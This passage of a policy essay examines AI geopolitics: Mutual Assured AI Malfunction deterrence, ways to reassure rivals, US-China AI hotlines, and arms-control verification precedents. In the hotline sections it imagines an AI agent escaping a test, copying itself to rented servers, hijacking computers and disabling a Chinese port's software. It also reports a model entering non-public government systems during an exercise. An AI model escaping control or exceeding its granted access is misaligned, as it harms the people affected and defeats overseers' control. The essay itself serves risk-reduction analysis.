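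Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, and Chinese companies are only months behind. Unless China slowed down too, his plan could provide only part of the time he wants.

A rival does not have to share Western values to hold back, because an AI system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could harm China too. This is the best reply to the sceptics, but it works only if Chinese leaders believe the danger is real, and they may discount warnings from American companies that would profit from a Chinese slowdown. They would probably find evidence from China's own tests more persuasive. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urges governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to use it as an excuse to entrench American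 laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

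## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project, and ways to reassure rivals

A state that seeks a decisive military lead has little reason to fear harming itself, so its rival may try to stop it. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed turning such efforts into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Other writers would rather have the leading state convince its rivals that its lead does not threaten them.

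### How the threat would work

MAIM starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect such a state to develop weapons much faster than its rivals, perhaps including some that could defeat their nuclear forces. Russia, they write, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Powerful states would therefore act before a rival got that far, in roughly this sequence:

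1. A state learns that a rival's AI project could soon bring dominance.
2. It threatens to disable the project. It can begin with covert interference and, if the project continues, move up to open cyber attacks and finally to military strikes on data centres.
3. The rival concludes that the project would probably fail, or provoke something worse, and holds back.

If each great power makes this threat, none dares to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. Such a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It also carries a high risk of losing control, because the systems would change very fast with very little human supervision.

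Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone, to keep it from acquiring a capability. Although the name recalls mutual assured destruction, this is mainly deterrence by denial rather than by threat of retaliation. It does not depend on the rival knowing who is responsible, since repeated breakdowns discourage a project's owner either way. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace, because neither side in the Cold War could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to do so.

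Hendrycks and Khoja compare their idea to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that states take preventive action, but otherwise the comparison gives MAIM only limited support. The Stuxnet cyberattack did not end the programme, and the United States was bombing Iran's nuclear sites years later, in 2025. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

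The threat can work between those two countries only if each can see what the other is building and both know what would trigger sabotage. The sabotage also has to succeed, and the two governments have to keep the conflict from growing into a war. Critics doubt that any of these conditions would be met.

### Seeing a project and knowing where the line is

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, points out that foreign governments can count chips and data centres most easily, but that better algorithms also matter and are much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, which it had trained for far less than American companies spent on theirs. Governments could also overestimate a rival's progress.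 American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was about to pull ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose a state watches 20 projects, one of which is dangerous. Its analysts recognise a dangerous project nine times in ten and wrongly flag a harmless one one time in ten. On average, they would raise about two false alarms for every correct one.

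More spying would reduce such errors. But the AI Frontiers commentary notes that a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research too, and that a state afraid of sabotage has good reason to spread false information about its own progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily, and most laboratories have weak security. They are right that the uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a government that has promised to act on what it sees will do more damage when it is wrong.

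They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would make mistakes less likely. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay he wrote in his own name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this is circular, because a state can hardly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. He thinks the state would have to threaten something else its rival values, and that the rival would resist this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ordinary espionage is enough to start with, and that inspections can come later.

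The line is also hard to draw. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by small steps. A state can practise "salami slicing", taking a series of small steps, none of which alone would justify an attack. A line at full recursion has this weakness because AI already helps to build its successors, and nobody can name the date on which that help will become full automation. Abecassis adds that if the final stage took only days or weeks, a rival would notice that the line had been crossed too late to respond.

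Hendrycks and Khoja think that stage would more likely last months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyber attack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating, and no enemy has tested them by shutting down the power grid. This is weak evidence, because an enemy may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A vague threat is also less useful against gradual, profitable activity, because a government can keep telling itself that its rival would not attack over the next small step.

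Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute. Other states could detect a breach more easily and would have longer to respond. But governments would also delay useful AI, and they would have to threaten an attack over activity that most of the world now regards as ordinary business.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project

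A company can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. He also describes exercises in which players acting as the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, which slows both. Neither sabotage nor military strikes had halted AI development in the games he had seen, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

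If sabotage only destroys the project, it may not deter a determined state, as Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in an earlier critique. A government that gives up its programme loses it just as surely as one that suffers an attack, so it may as well try. To take some invented figures, suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage would succeed 80 per cent of the time, the project still has an expected value of 20, twice its cost, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to make the project not worth its cost, or more than 99 per cent if dominance is worth 1,000.

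The threatening state could make up the difference with punishment. If the prize is worth 100 and sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, an expected penalty above 10 would be enough. But the penalty would have to fall on something other than the AI project, and Abecassis warns that attacks on other targets are much more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop superintelligence. A state that fears attack has to put money and time into protecting its project, which slows it down. It may also choose less dangerous methods if its rival ties the threat specifically to recursion. And if it ignores repeated warnings, other governments learn something about its intentions. These points are reasonable, but they support a more modest claim than the name MAIM suggests. The system would give governments some years to negotiate, and its value would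 depend on whether they did.

### Whether a state would dare to attack

A nuclear power may be able to deter a rival from carrying out a threat to attack it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Mazarr doubts that either America or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both governments watching for an ambiguous moment of danger.

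Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it could plainly see its rival's AI improving itself extremely fast.

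Whether a state sabotages a rival's AI project depends heavily on what its leaders believe about AI. Suppose they count domination by the rival as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 500. Sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working and a 5 per cent chance of starting the war. The expected loss from attacking is then 25, so an attack makes sense only if leaders think the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to achieve dominance otherwise. If they come to see domination as four times as bad, that threshold falls to 12.5 per cent. A government could therefore tolerate a rival's project one year and be ready to attack it the next solely because its opinion of the technology had changed.

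Hendrycks and Khoja accept that escalation is a serious danger but blame the AI race rather than their proposal. They argue that without an agreed sequence of warnings, a frightened state might go straight to war. They think this is most likely if a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, loses hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. They answer the objection that attacking a data centre is far outside accepted behaviour by arguing that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

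A sequence of small steps gives both sides more chances to stop, but it also makes the first step easier to take, and a government that has begun may find it hard to back down in public. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could instead reject MAIM, protect and conceal its AI projects, and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without close coordination between the two countries.

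In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AI for itself, as well as out of fear of being overtaken. Taiwan is the most obvious place where both motives could apply, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

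### Promises a frightened rival could believe

If fear of domination could drive a rival to attack, the leading state has a selfish reason to reduce that fear. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They do not assume that AI would give it such power, but a rival might start a war merely because it believed so.

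They adapt a standard game from international relations. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If it does not attack, the leader gains decisive power and chooses whether to use it. In an invented example, each side would lose 30 in a war, and the rival would lose 200 if it were dominated. An aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating its rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival is better off attacking if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 15 per cent.

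Talk alone should not change that estimate, because an aggressive leader would say the same things as a restrained one. Costly signals are more informative, and Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
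| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in another country |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the money if it acts as it signalled | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses in a war |

Most of these examples come from research on how states show that they are willing to *fight*, and they work less well for showing that a state will hold back. In the invented example, a restrained leader would pay a sunk cost of up to 30 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the same war and then gain 100 by dominating its rival. Sunk costs and installment costs both fail to reassure the rival, because the state it most fears is the one most willing to pay them.

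Tying hands can work because a leader is penalized only if it breaks its promise. But the penalty would have to be at least 100 to restrain an aggressive leader, and the penalty from a loss of reputation may be much smaller. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a state that dominated them would need their cooperation much less.

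A penalty that matters to a state today may not matter once AI has made it far stronger or richer, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. Forfeiting $100 billion, for example, would hurt any government now but might be trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which a state's intentions change, as American policy on cyber operations did under Trump. A rival may trust the current president but fear the next one, or fear that overwhelming power would change the current president's mind.

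Reducible costs avoid some of these weaknesses by putting something valuable at stake. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. Because the chips would remain useful, the United States could leave them there indefinitely. But the host would need to hold so many chips that losing them would outweigh the gains from domination, and a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might be strong enough to take the chips back. It would at least have to overpower its rival and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest admit that the American government is very unlikely to accept this arrangement today.

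### Giving up the ability to dominate

The strongest reassurance would be a foreclosure guarantee, which makes domination impossible or extremely difficult rather than just expensive. One example is an AI system that reliably refuses to design weapons for attacking other countries, even when its own government orders it to. Another is a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace.

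If a rival could be sure of such a guarantee, neither a shift in power nor a change of president would matter. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also need to check the systems it knew about and make sure no secret ones existed, just as it would need to make sure the United States was not building ordinary missiles to replace the restricted ones. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that led to them.

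The guarantee would also have to survive each new generation of AI, so any system that helps to build its successor would have to pass the restriction on. Patell and Guest warn that this could make AI more dangerous in another way, because people may need to change a system's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong. If no future president could remove a restriction, engineers might also be unable to fix it.

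More modest measures are available sooner. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Congress could demand a larger say before any first strike, though it would have to word the requirement carefully to cover attacks by AI systems. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI attack might meet neither condition. Any assurance would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

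None of these measures would reassure a rival that was certain of being dominated, but few governments are likely to be certain. In the earlier example, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 15 per cent. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can confer decisive power and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get that power first. If it also thinks the United States would be 80 per cent likely to use the power, the chance of domination is 20 per cent and the rival attacks. If the safeguards cut the likelihood of use to 50 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 12.5 per cent and the rival does not attack. The safeguards only have this effect if they bind the government to some extent, since a rival should discount any gesture that an aggressive state would willingly copy.

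### What each approach asks a rival to believe

MAIM deters a leading state only if that state believes its rival can see its AI project, can disable it and would risk a war to do so. These beliefs are mostly about what the rival can do now, so the rival can support them by showing some of its abilities. Reassurance is harder to support with evidence, because the weaker state has to judge how leaders who may not yet be in office would use a kind of power that no state has ever had.

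However, MAIM also requires reassurance. A threat gives a state reason to halt its project only if the state believes that its rival won't sabotage the project anyway or use the pause to overtake it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to solve this problem with mutual inspections, which would also make foreclosure guarantees more believable.

The two approaches conflict most directly over how well states should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable, and would treat heavy protection combined with a refusal to negotiate as a sign of hostile intentions. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026)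 likewise proposes deterring conflict through resilience, without holding back American progress. Protecting data centres would make sabotage less tempting, but it would also make a secret bid for dominance harder to detect.

Mazarr accepts this risk because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance would put one country at another's mercy. Recent evidence only partly supports him. The improvement in AI hacking between April and December 2026 was confined to one kind of skill, as he would predict, but it took just eight months. If a broader advance came that quickly in a country with well-protected data centres, no limited action could stop it, and a rival would have to accept that country's lead or go to war.

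## Hotlines and incident notification

An AI accident could start a conflict that no government planned. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese port, officials in Beijing would see the damage before they knew the cause, and it might look exactly like the result of an American cyber attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that rivals who already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

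### How a warning changes a rival's judgement

Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese officials at first see a 40 per cent chance that the port is under attack. They think the United States would warn them of a real accident 80 per cent of the time, and that an attacker would send a false warning as cover 20 per cent of the time. The chance of an attack then falls to about 14 per cent if a warning arrives and rises to about 73 per cent if none does.

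A working channel therefore makes silence more alarming. A government that does not yet know that one of its companies has lost control of an agent will send no warning, and so will look guilty. The warning also has to be hard to fake. If an attacker were just as likely to send one as an innocent government, the officials' estimate would stay at 40 per cent. A warning is more convincing if it includes something an attacker would not give away, such as instructions for stopping the agent.

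### Three Cold War measures

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. He later had his acceptance of a settlement read out on Moscow radio to save time. The American and Soviet governments agreed on a hotline on 20 June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave leaders time to think and avoided misunderstandings over tone of voice. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the recipient. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Operators tested the line every hour.

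The hotline may have prevented a misunderstanding on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet forces nearby might have thought the United States was joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about the attack and explain that the aircraft were only going to investigate. He asked Kosygin to inform the others concerned, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

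Ships' captains, rather than national leaders, started many dangerous encounters. American and Soviet crews shadowed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships two days in a row. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 required ships to keep clear of those they were watching and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Crews had to signal their intentions, and each navy had to give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés handled complaints, and officers from both navies met regularly to review them.

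The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail. Dangerous encounters became less common, although better relations in the early 1970s probably helped. The agreement could do little about deliberate collisions, such as those in February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about the right to sail there.

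The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following April and handled routine messages. The American centre was in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry, and both were staffed day and night. They exchanged notices in standard formats. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gave at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile test, including the planned date and the launch and impact areas. A radar operator who saw the launch could then match it to the notice. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too.

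A notice cannot prevent a false alarm unless it reaches the people watching for an attack. In January 1995 a scientific rocket off Norway resembled an American missile on Russian radar, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

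### When China did not take the call

On 28 January 2023 a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. The Pentagon revealed on 2 February that it was tracking the balloon. China made its first public statement about it the next day, describing it as a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. The US government called it a spy balloon and shot it down on 4 February. Immediately afterwards the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

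The telephone link between the two defence ministries, in place since 2008, was working, but Chinese leaders withheld military contact when they were angry. They had already cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese analysts also argue that crisis channels mainly help the United States, because they make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. The Soviet Union had less reason for this objection, because its own navy was shadowing American ships around the world.

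The two militaries resumed contact after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The balloon case suggests that an AI channel should require each side to at least acknowledge a message, even when it refuses to discuss anything else. It also shows the value of an early warning, because China's explanation would have been easier to believe if it had come on 28 January, before the Pentagon announced anything.

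### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as a preparatory meeting that produced no major agreement. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published the statement, and China's summary of the meeting made the same point. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a president could still rely on AI to detect an attack or recommend a response.

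Official talks then lapsed for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) finds this remarkable given how fast AI was developing. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

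Trump was much less enthusiastic in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

After Xi's visit of 23–25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the Chinese wording also appears in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

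| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

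The texts agree on everything important except the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. But China's text uses "AI" throughout. The difference would matter if an American official took "super intelligence" literally and decided that an accident with an ordinary model did not count. Berkowitz notes that the governments have not explained which incidents are serious enough to report through the channel or what a notice would contain.

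The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

In a November speech, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either country to promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He also expected the talks to cover safety checks before companies release advanced systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list that subject. Two days before the leaders met again, neither government had announced a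 separate date for the November exchange or said who would staff the channel.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's view rather than as something "the two sides agreed", a phrase it uses elsewhere. It does not mention military AI.

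The claims of a wider agreement come from spoken remarks by American officials. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on basic safety limits, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) stresses their differences. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". No written statement released after the talks includes this.

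Bessent's own wording also varied. In the same interview, he spoke of "any military decisions" but also of only "major" actions and operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone strike on one vehicle might fit the first description but not the second. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of 2024, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still involved. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The 2024 statement is much narrower, but both governments put it in writing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

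### Why this is not arms control

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan would judge them by whether they make the rivals' behaviour more transparent and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

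That is a fair standard, and it explains how Trump could reject international regulation while his Treasury secretary negotiated a hotline. But a channel that requires so little of governments may also give them an excuse to stop there. In September, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for much more, starting with small agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways to verify commitments and a global alert system. A hotline would help with an accident like the one at the imaginary port, but it would not slow the race that makes such accidents more likely.

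### An agent escapes and disrupts a foreign port

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks out of a test at two in the morning, copies itself to rented servers and starts taking over other computers to gain processing power. By five it has disabled the software that schedules cranes at a Chinese port, and nobody in the US government knows yet.

The two governments would need to agree in advance on what triggers a notice. If they required notice only after serious damage, it would come too late, and the rule would not cover intrusions that look like spying. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but China might have treated the same intrusion as espionage. It would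 be better to require notice when an AI system has escaped its operator's control and has entered, or is likely to enter, computers in the other country without permission.

The victim should be able to start the exchange too. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if an accidental or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. Similarly, China could ask about strange activity at the port before the American company had noticed anything. This would also help when nobody knows which country is responsible, such as when criminals in a third country are running a Chinese model with public weights.

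It is less clear who should send the notice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that in both countries the people who understand frontier models best often lack political authority, while those with authority cannot evaluate the models. In the United States, CAISI can test a model, but Treasury and the State Department deal with China. One solution would be a centre staffed at all hours, like the nuclear risk reduction centres opened in 1988. The company would have to report to it at once, and the centre's duty officer could send a first notice without waiting for the cabinet. The Chinese centre would have to alert the port's engineers as well as the foreign ministry. Otherwise the warning could fail to reach the people who need it, as Norway's notice of a rocket launch did in 1995. The UN's directory of contacts for cyber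 incidents could serve as a fallback for notifying other affected countries.

The company could report more details as it learned them. The deadlines here are illustrative and start when the company has good reason to suspect an escape.

| Deadline | Contents of the notice | What the sender might fear to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | When the agent escaped, which network addresses it is using, whether it is still running, and an assurance that nobody ordered the attack | That the company has lost control of it |
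| 12 hours | How to detect and block the agent, and which systems it has entered | Its hacking skills and the software flaws it used |
| 3 days | The likely cause and whether the company has shut down every copy | Weaknesses in the company's security |
| 30 days | What the company has changed to prevent another escape | Research methods and future plans |

An AI agent can do much more in an hour than a government can. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into AISI's hardest test network, so a notice that took a day to clear could arrive after the damage was done. States would have to send the first notice with gaps and mistakes, and both sides would have to accept corrections.

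The software flaw is probably the hardest thing to share. If the agent had found a previously unknown flaw, the port would need the details to protect itself properly. But China could use those details against American computers until the manufacturer issued a fix, and American spies might lose a way into foreign networks. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Here that could mean first sending the agent's addresses and a way to block it, then sharing the flaw once a fix was ready.

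The company would also worry about lawsuits, and the government about sanctions or demands for compensation. The two countries could agree that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. China might not want to confirm that the port had stopped working, since its reply would show the United States which attacks succeed and how quickly Chinese defenders detect them.

A military agent would be the hardest case, because its owner might not want to admit it existed. The owner could send only the addresses and the blocking instructions, without explaining who had built the agent or why. That might be enough to get the port running again, but it would give China little reason to believe the attack had been an accident.

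## Checking whether states keep to limits

A government that reports an AI accident decides what to reveal. If two rivals agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Verification refers to the methods parties use to check that others are keeping to an agreement.

### Why inspections can reveal too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows compliance can also expose weaknesses. An inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where they are and how to attack them. States can agree only if some level of access provides enough assurance without revealing too much, and often no such level exists. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this argument to AI, beginning with the 1963 talks on a full nuclear test ban.

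Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites, which would also have given the other side a chance to spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a technical expert.

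The number of visits still mattered. If instruments detected 20 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random, three visits would have a 15 per cent chance of catching the test and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. If four of the tremors were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 51 per cent with three visits and 85 per cent with seven. Three visits might therefore have discouraged a testing programme, but they would have done little to discourage a single test.

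The governments settled for a treaty that did not ban underground nuclear tests. Seismology has since improved, and a worldwide network of sensors now monitors for such tests from outside the testing country. But the full test ban that states signed in 1996 has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, concludes that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and expects the same for AI.

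### Counting missiles and inspecting chemical plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles and launchers at declared bases, watched crews destroy them, and monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country around the clock. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

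The Soviet Union kept a longer-range missile, the SS-25, whose canister could have hidden a banned SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this test with AI, for which no comparable measurement can establish that a system will not cause harm. The lack of such a measurement is a good argument against a treaty that requires AI to be "safe", but a weaker one against a treaty that limits the number of chips.

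The later START treaties limited long-range weapons, so inspectors had to count warheads too. New START, signed in 2010, allowed up to 18 visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and the host country opened its nose to show how many warheads it carried, with covers hiding their design. If one missile in ten had carried extra warheads, ten random checks would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Each missile also had a unique identifying number, which inspectors could check against a shared database.

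The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer precedent for AI because it covers civilian industry as well as arsenals. Its inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The inspectors also visit commercial plants, where a company may cover sensitive equipment if it can show them in another way that it is complying. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no inspectors.

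A member of the chemical convention can also demand a "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member state at short notice, and that state cannot refuse. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has used this right. Governments probably fear that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them, and that the accused state would demand one in return.

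Syria's case shows the danger of relying on states' own declarations. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. But in April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

### The decline of verified agreements

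Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019. The first START treaty, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI limit, did have successors. The United States and Russia extended the last of them, New START, for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of violations, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend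 it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American doubts about the size of the US arsenal as China's grew.

The count of new agreements somewhat exaggerates the decline, because lasting treaties do not need replacing and chemical weapons inspections continue. But the two largest nuclear powers no longer inspect each other's forces. Wan and colleagues think verified agreements are possible only when both sides trust each other and feel very vulnerable. The United States and China may both come to feel that vulnerable, but they have little trust in each other.

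### From a goal to a claim that outsiders can check

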